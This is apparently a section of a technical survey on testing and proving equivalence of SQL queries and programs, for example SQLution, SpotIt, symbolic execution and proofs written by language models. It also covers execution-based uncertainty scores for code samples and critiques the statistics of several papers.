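SQLution limits the number of different rows, each of which can occur any number of times. With a limit of one, it can separate `SELECT a FROM r` from `SELECT DISTINCT a FROM r`, using a table that holds the same row twice. VeriEQL and Polygon need a limit of two for this pair. The difference can be much larger. If the flight table allowed duplicates, two different rows would be enough to separate the two airline queries: 501 copies of a flight on 1 January and 500 copies of one on 1 February. A key on the flight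 number would rule that database out.

U-expressions don't represent row order, so SQLution handles sorting separately. It replaces `LIMIT` with a condition on how many rows come earlier, and it compares two `ORDER BY` clauses by looking for two rows that they put in opposite orders. If only one of the queries sorts its result, SQLution treats the pair as inequivalent if the other can return two different rows. When clustering sampled queries, this rule would separate a query with an unrequested `ORDER BY` from the same query without it, which is a false split if the user doesn't care about the order.

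The main test used 997 pairs from Spider, each made up of a query from the text-to-SQL system DAIL-SQL and Spider's reference query. Existing provers and checkers, with manual review of the remaining cases, had established that 271 pairs were inequivalent. SQLution could process all 997. Polygon could process 716, including 162 of the inequivalent ones. The numbers of pairs for which each tool found a counterexample are lower:

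| Row limit | VeriEQL | Polygon | SQLution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 105 | 191 |
| 2 | 79 | 138 | 257 |
| 3 | 81 | 140 | 265 |
| 4 | 81 | 140 | 269 |

SQLution separated the last two pairs with a limit of ten. Most of its lead comes from supporting SQL features that Polygon cannot process, such as `INTERSECT` and `EXCEPT`. It was also faster on inequivalent pairs that both tools support, with a median of 8 milliseconds against Polygon's 47.

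These figures give an idea of how many false merges a bounded check would cause. Polygon found no counterexample for 576 of the 716 pairs it could process, but 22 of those 576 were inequivalent, so treating them all as equivalent would be wrong about 4% of the time. For SQLution, the error rate is 10% with a limit of one (80 of 806 pairs), 2% with a limit of two (14 of 740) and 0.3% with a limit of four (2 of 728). These rates may well be higher for queries more complex than Spider's.

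SQLution does not support recursive queries or window functions, which calculate a value for each row from a set of related rows. It also excludes queries that sort by a column with repeated values, because the order of the tied rows is undefined. Ding and colleagues dropped 37 of the original 1,034 Spider pairs for this reason.

### SpotIt

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks run a system's query and the reference query on one database and count the system's query as correct if the results match. Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt to find out how often such a match is a coincidence. They took the queries that the ten text-to-SQL systems mentioned earlier wrote for 1,533 BIRD questions. For each query that passed BIRD's test, SpotIt searched for a database with up to five rows per table on which the query and the reference gave different results.

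SpotIt extends VeriEQL, which stores a date as a single number and so can compare two dates but not extract the year. SpotIt uses separate unknowns for year, month and day, with conditions for month lengths and leap years. It also handles more text operations and, like BIRD, compares results as sets. These additions raised the share of query pairs that it could turn into a formula from about 85% to about 95%. SpotIt then runs both queries on each counterexample in a real database system and discards the counterexample if the results match. Between 93% and 96% of counterexamples passed, depending on the text-to-SQL system. Finding a counterexample took under four seconds on average.

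In a second version of the evaluation, the researchers pooled the counterexamples for all ten systems and ran every system's query on them. Accuracy fell for all ten, and the order of the top six changed:

| System | BIRD's test | SpotIt | SpotIt, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B model | 71.3% (1st) | 58.8% (3rd) | 57.8% (4th) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.8% (1st) | 59.1% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.9% (6th) | 55.0% (6th) |
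| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4th) | 59.5% (2nd) | 59.0% (2nd) |
| CSC-SQL, 7B model | 69.2% (5th) | 58.5% (4th) | 58.0% (3rd) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% (6th) | 56.6% (5th) | 55.8% (5th) |

Across the ten systems, SpotIt lowered measured accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and pooling lowered it by up to one point more. The paper's introduction gives a range of 11.3% to 14.2%, which does not match its results table. On BIRD's test, less than four points separated the top six systems, so errors of this size could easily change their ranking.

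One question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where `-` and `+-` are the normal results. The reference query has the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so this condition excludes only `-`. A model's query correctly excludes both. Both queries return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's database. But on a database whose only patient has the result `+-`, the reference query returns that patient's birthday and the model's query returns nothing.

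Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the faulty references and ambiguous questions described earlier. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 counterexamples for the 32B version of CSC-SQL. The generated query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference was wrong. SpotIt had found databases on which 207 of this system's queries gave different results from their references. If the sample is representative, about 54 of these queries were wrong, which would lower accuracy by 3.5 percentage points instead of 13.5.

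Clustering depends only on whether two queries differ, not on which one is wrong. Of the queries that matched the reference on BIRD's database, between 15% and 21%, depending on the system, gave a different result on another small database. Grouping queries by their results on BIRD's database alone would have merged all these pairs. The true share of coincidental matches is probably higher, because SpotIt counts a pair as matching if it runs out of time, cannot encode the queries or would need more than five rows to show a difference. However, two samples from one model may be more alike than a model's query and a human's, so the share could differ for pairs of sampled queries.

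SpotIt's counterexamples satisfy the declared keys, but they can still contain values that would never occur in a real hospital or shop. Zhu and colleagues mention a later version, SpotIt+ v3, that lets the user add rules about the data.

Klopfenstein and colleagues also tried SpotIt on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark. GPT-5's queries passed the benchmark's test on 57 of them. SpotIt could encode the query pairs for 29 of those 57, and it found counterexamples for eight. OmniSQL, a specialised text-to-SQL model, passed on 46 questions, of which SpotIt could encode 28 and found counterexamples for 16. SpotIt couldn't encode the remaining pairs mainly because it doesn't support window functions.

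## Comparing programs in general-purpose languages

An SQL query without recursion always finishes, and the columns of its input tables are known in advance. A Python or C program can loop or recurse any number of times, and its input can be a string, a list of lists or a file of any length. Even if the size of the input is limited, as it is in the SQL checkers, the program may never stop.

Memory adds a second difficulty. These two lines of Python create values that look the same when printed:

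```
a = [[0] * 3] * 2
b = [[0] * 3 for _ in range(2)]
```

But `a` contains one inner list twice, so `a[0][0] = 1` changes both of its rows, while the same assignment to `b` changes only the first. A checker has to track which names refer to the same object as well as what the object contains. Pointers cause the same problem in C. A C program can also read past the end of an array, after which the language standard allows anything to happen.

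Most programs also call library code. The standard version of Python implements `sorted` in C, for example, so a tool that analyses Python code needs a separate description of what `sorted` does. Many packages have no such description.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values. At each branch, the tool follows one side and records the condition for going that way. At the end of a path, it has a path condition, which describes the inputs that lead there, and a symbolic output, which is the result written in terms of the unknowns. Take two functions that calculate a baggage fee for a bag of w kilograms, where w is a whole number:

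```
def f(w):
    if w > 20:
        return 30 + 5 * (w - 20)
    return 30

def g(w):
    extra = w - 20
    if extra < 0:
        extra = 0
    return 30 + 5 * extra
```

Each function has two paths. To compare them, we take every pair of paths whose conditions can hold together and ask an SMT solver for a w that satisfies both conditions and makes the outputs differ:

| Path in f | Path in g | Both hold when | Output of f | Output of g |
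|---|---|---|---|---|
| w > 20 | w < 20 | Never | – | – |
| w > 20 | w ≥ 20 | w > 20 | 30 + 5(w − 20) | 30 + 5(w − 20) |
| w ≤ 20 | w < 20 | w < 20 | 30 | 30 |
| w ≤ 20 | w ≥ 20 | w = 20 | 30 | 30 + 5(w − 20) |

The outputs in the last row look different but are equal for the only weight that reaches that row. The solver finds no w that makes the outputs differ for any pair, so the functions are equivalent. If g began with `extra = w - 19`, the solver might return w = 20, for which f gives 30 and g gives 35.

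A branch inside a loop can make the number of paths grow exponentially. In the passenger count, each passenger is either over 60 or not, so a list of n passengers has 2^n paths, which is 1,024 for ten passengers and over a million for twenty. Some tools avoid this doubling by merging the two sides of a branch into one formula. But the list can have any length, so a tool that explores paths one length at a time has to stop at some length. A search that stops at ten passengers would not detect that the program mentioned earlier reads only the first 100.

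Proving equivalence for inputs of every length requires induction, which needs a statement relating the two programs' variables after each pass through the loop. In the earlier induction for two passenger programs, the statement was that their running counts were equal. Such a statement is harder to find if the second program sorts the ages and then searches for the first age above 60, because it has no running count to compare.

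### Regression verification

If two programs have the same structure, a tool can often do the induction automatically. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed this idea in 2009 under the name regression verification, to check that a new version of a program still behaves like the old one. These two functions count ages above 60 recursively:

```
def f(ages):
    if not ages: return 0
    rest = f(ages[1:])
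    return rest + 1 if ages[0] > 60 else rest

def g(ages):
    if not ages: return 0
    if ages[0] >= 61: return 1 + g(ages[1:])
    return g(ages[1:])
```

The method replaces the recursive calls to f and g with calls to one unknown function U, constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. This removes the recursion, so a single solver query can compare the two bodies, and for whole-number ages they agree whatever U returns. If the recursive calls agree, the outer calls do too, so f and g agree on lists of every length. The rule proves only partial equivalence, so a separate argument has to show that both functions finish.

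For larger programs, Godlin and Strichman's tool turns loops into recursive functions and pairs each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. It starts with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it can replace calls to either function with calls to the same unknown function. Checking a small edit to a large program then requires only small queries.

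Suppose a third passenger program passes its running count as a second argument, `h(ages, count)`. Its inner call has different inputs from f's, so U cannot stand for both, and the query fails even though the programs do the same thing. A failed query therefore doesn't prove that two programs differ, because the solver may have chosen a U that behaves like neither function. Strichman's later work on unbalanced recursion relaxes the matching for some pairs of recursive functions.

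Two versions of a program usually share most of their functions and loops, but two independent samples may not. This kind of matching should work well for the passenger count, because many samples will have one loop with one test inside. If one sample solves a problem by recursive search and another by filling in a table, there may be nothing to match.

### Translation validation

Compilers raise a similar question, because they rewrite programs to make them faster and can introduce errors in the process. One solution is to prove the compiler itself correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes this approach for CompCert, a C compiler. The proof shows that each construct in the language translates correctly, then extends the result to whole programs by induction on their structure. Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced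 in 1998, instead checks each compiled program against its source.

In 2000, George Necula applied translation validation to GCC, a widely used C compiler, by comparing the program before and after each optimisation pass. Each pass makes a limited kind of change, so the validator can usually work out which points in the two versions correspond. Nuno Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 (2021) for LLVM, the system behind many current compilers. Alive2 checks each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss errors, but it found 47 new bugs when they ran it on LLVM's own tests. Two programs sampled from a model aren't connected by a series of small changes, so a validator would have to work out which points correspond without that help.

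Translation validation also checks a one-sided relation. If x is an `int`, a C compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with 1. The two can differ only when x is the largest possible `int`, where the addition overflows and the C standard allows any result. The reverse replacement would be wrong, because 1 has a defined value for every x. Clustering needs a symmetric relation, so the check would have to succeed in both directions.

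### Sharma and David's clustering algorithm

Sharma and David use symbolic execution, which does not require the programs to have matching structures. Their tool, CrossHair, calls each Python function with objects that behave like ordinary numbers or strings but record every operation. The clustering then works as follows:

1. Put each invalid program in a cluster of its own.
2. For every pair of valid programs, search for an input on which they behave differently. CrossHair spends at most five seconds on a path and ten seconds on a pair.
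3. If the search finds no such input in time, treat the pair as equivalent.
4. Merge along chains, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster.

The paper describes a stricter check, which compares paths that have the same path condition and includes every variable on the path. Taken literally, this check would separate f and g in the baggage example, because their path conditions do not match. It would also separate passenger programs that loop over positions from those that loop over items. Sharma and David put the passenger programs in one cluster, so their implementation presumably compares only outputs or similar behaviour.

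Steps 3 and 4 can override a counterexample. Suppose CrossHair finds an input that separates A from C but times out when comparing B with each of them. Both timeouts count as matches, so all three programs end up in one cluster even though A and C are known to differ. Sharma and David do not report how many pairs timed out, so readers cannot estimate how often this happened.

### The LiveCodeBench results

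The evaluation used LiveCodeBench, a collection of 831 problems from programming competitions. Sharma and David sampled five programs per problem and measured correctness as the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. GPT-3.5 averaged 47.2% on easy problems, 25.2% on medium ones and 17.8% on hard ones. CodeGen-6B, a smaller open model, averaged 14.7% on the easy problems and did not attempt the others. The correlations for the easy problems were:

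| Score | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, symbolic execution, length-adjusted probabilities | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Entropy, symbolic execution, equal weights | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information, symbolic execution | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Entropy, clusters based on text | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Mutual information, clusters based on text | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Model's probability for its top program | 0.17 | 0.02 |

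Mutual information here measures how much the model's next answer depends on an earlier answer added to the prompt. The first five scores should correlate negatively with correctness, and the last positively.

Most of the difference for GPT-3.5 came from comparing behaviour instead of text. But a correlation of −0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in correctness, and −0.24 for about 6%. The paper calls the correlation strong in its abstract and conclusion, weak in its list of contributions, and both in its discussion. Several of the printed p-values fit samples of about 100 problems better than the full set of 239 easy problems, so some problems may be missing from the calculation.

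If "invalid" in step 1 of the algorithm means that a program doesn't run, five broken programs form five clusters and get the maximum entropy. The score then partly reflects how many programs are broken, which a syntax check could find without symbolic execution. Sharma and David do not separate this effect from disagreement between working programs.

The abstention experiment counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of the tests, so some accepted programs still failed a few. The threshold on the model's probability wrongly accepted a program in 26.8% of cases. The entropy threshold does much better, even if it wrongly accepts programs at the rate of about 1% estimated earlier.

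### The printed entropy formula

Sharma and David leave out the weight p and print the entropy as −Σ log p. They also use base-10 logarithms to get their value of 7.4 for the three wrong passenger programs. With natural logarithms it would be about 17, compared with 0.005 for Shannon entropy. The formula probably comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who estimate semantic entropy by averaging −log p over the clusters. Without the weights, the least likely cluster adds the most to the sum, even if the model would almost never produce it.

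With five equally weighted programs, there are seven possible ways to divide them into clusters by size:

| Cluster sizes | −Σ log p | −Σ p log p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| 4, 1 | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3.44 | 1.05 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3.73 | 0.95 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5.74 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8.05 | 1.61 |

The two formulas mostly rank uncertainty in the same order. However, the printed formula gives a higher score when one program differs from the other four than when five programs split three to two, while Shannon entropy does the reverse. The worked example in the paper uses the unweighted sum, so the experiments may have used it too. That would probably change the equal-weight results only a little, but it could change the results based on model probabilities much more. A threshold chosen for one formula would not suit the other.

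### Model-written proofs about compiled programs

A proof about all inputs would avoid both the depth limit and the timeout convention, but such proofs used to take too much expert work. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose proof of correctness took experts years. Language models have since made it practical to attempt proofs for much larger amounts of code.

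The largest demonstration is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. It starts from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each fuzz test has a small entry-point program that passes the input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements about the compiled programs, and Claude wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq to check.

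According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions has about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

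The guarantee holds for a model of a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover libraries loaded while the program runs or faulty hardware. Some targets remained unproved. RISC-V is less common than the x86 processors in most laptops and servers, but eight days later Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the whole run of an x86 Linux program.

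Proving that two programs don't crash doesn't establish whether they are equivalent. For example, FindMax and FindMin can both run safely on every list and still return different numbers. Two smaller results in the same project come closer to establishing equivalence. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also produced an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of Python's behavior. The researchers then compared this interpreter with the standard Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

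Developers have also proved equivalence for production code. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on the Monad blockchain in which developers proved a property of a simplified model of the account-balance checks. They later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model, so the property holds for the function too.

### Vacuous proofs

A correct proof can still establish almost nothing, a problem verification researchers call vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term to Beer and colleagues, who pointed out in 2001 that a rule of the form "if A, then B" passes every check when A never happens.

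Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured a related problem in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from Li and colleagues (2025). In Dafny, an `ensures` clause states what a function's result must satisfy. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, 3.4% had one that did not refer to a separately defined specification, and 1.9% had one that did.

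The verifier still proved some useful facts about the other programs, such as that they terminate. The clauses were probably missing because the example function in the prompt had none. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful clause written directly in the function can still fail this check. And 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, so a nearly empty proof did not usually mean the program was wrong.

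The team's system requires every proof to refer to a specification, which helps only if the specification is strong enough. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in translating Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests.

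In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) passed stricter checks, including whether the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Many of the programs that failed these checks were probably correct but had inadequate specifications.

### One program as the specification for another

A proof of equivalence avoids much of this problem because nobody has to express the request as an `ensures` clause. The statement to prove is always that f(x) = g(x) for every valid input x. A program that returns 0 can satisfy a weak specification for the largest number in a list, but it cannot be equivalent to a function that returns the largest number. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses a similar idea for translating code from Rocq to Lean. People define once how to generate a translation's specification, and that definition is used for every item.

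If the conditions that define valid inputs contradict each other, no input is valid, and any two programs count as equivalent. Tolmach and Klaus retell an example of the same problem, in which a model had to formalise the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test for such contradictions. It replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and checks whether the proof still works. A theorem about the zeros of certain integrals prompted the test. Its formal statement had passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary language, but a later review found that two of its conditions were incompatible.

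That test would not catch every mistake. Suppose a model says that every record in a valid passenger list must have 15 characters and that every record must have 17. No record can satisfy both conditions, but the empty list does because it contains no records. The conditions are therefore consistent, and the `>` and `>=` programs both return 0 on the only valid input, so a correct proof would put them in the same cluster. Checking that a few ordinary passenger lists count as valid would reveal the error.

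The proof also has to be about the programs that the model sampled. If a language model first translates them into Lean, it may write what such programs usually do instead of what these ones do. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to formalise the code that etcd, a distributed database, uses to keep its copies in agreement. The result was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. This would be a serious failure for clustering, because if the translation of each passenger program contains the expected `>`, the programs that use `>=` will be put in the majority cluster.

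A mechanical translator with fixed rules avoids this, and so does proving statements about the compiled program directly, as Anthropic did. Either way, people have to trust the formal description of the language or processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions. Errors can also occur in the software that runs the verified code. For example, *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes feeding generated inputs to a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system.

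If all ten sampled programs are equivalent, nine proofs are enough to put them in one cluster, because each program after the first only has to be proved equivalent to one already in the cluster. Proving equivalence should take far less work for short functions like the passenger count than for a compiled library.

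## Test runs and language-model judges in place of proof

Instead of trying to prove that two samples are equivalent, most uncertainty methods for code either run the programs on test inputs and compare the outputs, or use a language model to judge whether the programs do the same thing. Unlike provers and bounded checkers, both approaches return an answer for almost every pair, but neither can prove that two programs agree on every input.

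### Execution signatures

An execution signature is the list of outputs that a program gives on a fixed set of test inputs. Suppose the inputs are three passenger lists, one with ages 30 and 70, one with ages 60 and 82, and one empty. A program that counts ages `> 60` has the signature (1, 1, 0), and one that counts ages `>= 60` has (1, 2, 0). Two programs go into the same cluster exactly when their signatures are identical. He et al. also record the error type when a program crashes, so two programs can match by failing in the same way.

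Matching by signature is transitive, so the clusters are always consistent. It also takes little compute, since testing ten programs on ten inputs needs 100 short runs and no pairwise comparison of the programs.

An input on which two signatures differ is a counterexample to equivalence, provided the input is valid and both programs are deterministic. Programs with matching signatures agree on the tested inputs but may still differ on others.

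### How many random inputs reveal a difference

Suppose two programs differ on a share ε of inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − ε, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so we need 299 inputs. A good approximation for small ε is 3/ε.

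| Share of inputs that differ | Missed by 10 inputs | Missed by 100 | Missed by 1,000 | Inputs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost never | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that a few hundred random tests are enough, because most real defects affect a sizable share of inputs. It includes off-by-one errors among these defects, but such errors can affect very few inputs. Suppose one program tests `a < b`, another tests `a <= b`, and we draw a and b independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to N. The conditions differ only when a = b, which happens with probability 1/N. A 95% chance of detecting the difference requires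 29 inputs when N = 10 and about three million when N = 1,000,000.

The size of each input also affects how many tests are needed. In the earlier example, where one passenger in a hundred is 60, separating `>` from `>=` with 95% probability takes 299 single-passenger lists but only three 100-passenger lists, because each 100-passenger list has a 63% chance of revealing the difference.

The formula assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which isn't true of inputs written by a language model. They may repeat a few typical cases or be chosen to include edge cases, so the number of inputs alone is a poor predictor of how many differences they will reveal.

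### Fuzzing and boundary values

Fuzzing generates test inputs automatically, often by randomly changing existing ones. He et al. start from valid inputs, change them in ways that suit each data type, and keep ten inputs per task. On LiveCodeBench, these inputs executed more than 91% of the lines and more than 87% of the branches in the sampled programs. About 95% of the inputs were distinct, but between 20% and 27% of runs crashed.

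Tests with high coverage can still miss boundary cases. Ages 30 and 70 exercise both branches of `age > 60` and of `age >= 60`, so they miss the difference between the two conditions, which appears only at age 60.

Ren and colleagues test boundary values directly. They use up to 20 inputs per task, half of them typical cases written by a language model and half chosen by data type: 0, −1, very large numbers, tiny fractions, empty lists and lists with one element. These values catch many crashes, but 60 is not a special value for any data type. It appears in the request and in the programs, so a generator that collects constants from the ten samples and tries each one and its neighbours would find this difference immediately. An SMT solver can also produce the 60, as in the earlier example with the two conditions.

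### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe use execution signatures to decide whether to return a program. A model writes n programs and m test inputs, without expected outputs. The confidence score is the share of programs in the largest cluster, which would be 0.7 for the passenger request. The system returns a program from that cluster if the score reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise.

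For each LiveCodeBench task, the researchers sampled 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. At one threshold, the system answered 36.8% of tasks with an error rate of 2%. At a stricter one, it answered 15.6% with no errors. These figures exclude seven tasks that accept several different outputs. With all 219 tasks included, the shares of tasks answered are 31.1% and 15.1%.

The result with no errors comes from only 33 answered tasks. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 33 correct answers out of 33 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same tasks, which makes the observed rates look better than they would on new tasks.

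They also derive an upper bound on the chance that a behaviour whose true share is well below τ reaches τ by luck. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. For 100 samples and a gap of 0.2, the paper puts this chance at about one in a million, but at its no-error threshold of 0.57, the same formula gives about one in 3,700. The bound concerns how common a behaviour is among the model's programs, not whether it is correct.

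Comparing outputs also doesn't measure speed. On 52 of the 219 tasks, the chosen approach was valid but too slow for the benchmark's tests.

### Grading how much the outputs differ

The distance d that He and colleagues use to weight each pair of clusters is the average difference between the two clusters' outputs over all test inputs. An input counts 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if they differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, it counts 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. From the distances they compute two scores:

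- Semantic distance entropy: SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, with each pair of clusters counted once.
- Dominant semantic distance entropy: DSDE = Σ pᵢ d꜀ᵢ, where c is the cluster of the first program sampled, which is the one the user would receive.

Suppose we run the ten passenger programs on ten lists, and only one list contains a sixty-year-old. The distance between the `>` and `>=` clusters is 0.1. If the program that reads the seat number disagrees with both of them on every list, its distance from each is 1. Then

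SDE = 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.104.

If the user gets a program from the majority, DSDE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. It is 0.17 for a `>=` program and 0.90 for the one that reads the seat number. Semantic entropy is 0.80 in all three cases, because it does not depend on which program the user gets.

The paper illustrates the scores with two LiveCodeBench tasks. In each, the sampled programs split eight to two between two clusters, so semantic entropy is 0.50. In the first task, the clusters differ on one input in ten, DSDE is 0.02, and the first program is correct. In the second, they differ on every input, DSDE is 0.80, and the first program is wrong. The gap in DSDE is partly due to the second task's first program belonging to the smaller cluster. If it had belonged to the larger one, DSDE would have been 0.20.

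The first of these tasks also shows how fuzzing can cause a false split. The program has to replace every digit of a number with the number's largest digit, so 523 becomes 555. The two clusters differ only on negative numbers. Two programs crash on the minus sign, while the other eight count it as a digit and turn −523 into 5555. If the task allows only positive numbers, all ten programs may be equivalent.

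### How well the graded scores predict correctness

He and colleagues also report AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. If two wrong programs score 0.9 and 0.3 and two correct ones score 0.1 and 0.5, the wrong program scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only the ranking, so we can't use it to set a threshold or to work out what share of accepted programs will be wrong.

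Their results on LiveCodeBench were:

| Score | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSDE | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.825 |
| SDE | 0.826 | 0.794 | 0.818 |
| HonestCoder (similarity of text and data flow) | 0.646 | 0.668 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy, clusters from a model judge | 0.607 | 0.639 | 0.687 |
| DiffTrust (based on incoherence) | 0.534 | 0.688 | 0.606 |

The paper also lists GPT-3.5, but most of its figures nearly match those for GPT-4o-mini, and HonestCoder's figures for the two models are identical to three decimals. The two models solved 31% and 49% of the tasks, so the matching figures may be a copying error.

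Most of the advantage seems to come from running the programs, not from measuring how much they differ. A separate table on time limits includes a score labelled SE, apparently ordinary entropy over the execution clusters. For GPT-4o-mini, SE reached 0.824, SDE 0.826 and DSDE 0.844. The distances in SDE therefore made almost no difference, while measuring distance from the program the user receives, as DSDE does, helped slightly.

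SDE is also not entirely new, because 2 × SDE estimates incoherence when no program crashes, using the test inputs in place of the input distribution. DiffTrust's much lower results must therefore come from how it compares or runs the programs.

By default, the fuzzer starts from the benchmark's own test inputs, which a new request would not have. Without them, DSDE's score for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787, and the lower score is probably a better guide to performance in practice. The score also fell to 0.668 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks often accept several outputs. On the easy LiveCodeBench tasks, DSDE was at chance (0.48) for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 95% of them and so left very few failures to rank.

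Raising the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000 did not measurably improve AUROC on a subset of 50 tasks. This is consistent with the detection arithmetic. The extra inputs may well have split some clusters, but AUROC changes only if the ranking of tasks changes, and 50 tasks are too few to show a modest improvement.

### Code-MUE

Ren and colleagues use a table W of pairwise agreement instead of clusters. Each entry is the share of test inputs on which two programs behave identically. They divide W by the number of programs and compute the eigenvalues λ of the result, which are never negative and add up to 1. The uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ, divided by its maximum.

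If every pair of programs agrees on all inputs or on none, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster shares p, and the formula gives the usual semantic entropy. Partial agreement lowers the entropy. In the passenger example, the `>` and `>=` programs agree on nine lists out of ten, so the eigenvalues are about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03, and the entropy before scaling is 0.46 instead of 0.80.

Ren and colleagues report rank correlations with correctness as strong as −0.98 and AUROC above 0.85 on several benchmarks. For the AUROC, they counted a task as solved if any of its 100 sampled programs passed the tests. A task therefore counts as solved even if 99 of the programs fail, although a user would then almost always receive a failing one. These AUROC figures measure whether the model can solve a task at all, so they are not comparable with those of He and colleagues.

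### Made-up databases for SQL

For SQL, a test input is a whole database. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called synthetic execution. For each question, a language model writes a small database, with missing values and duplicates where they might matter, and predicts the right answer for that database. The system then runs the candidate query on the database and rejects the query if its result differs from the prediction.

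In the second method, round-trip critique, a model translates the query back into a question without access to the original question. Another model call rates how well the two questions match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the query if the rating is below 4. A simple baseline is to ask a model directly whether the query is correct. All of these methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Checks that must all accept | Wrong queries rejected | Correct queries rejected |
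|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Round trip and synthetic execution | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

All three checks are needed to reject 64% of the errors, the paper's headline figure, and together they also reject almost a third of the correct queries. They raised the share of returned queries that were correct from 73% to 83%, but the system returned a query for only 59% of the questions.

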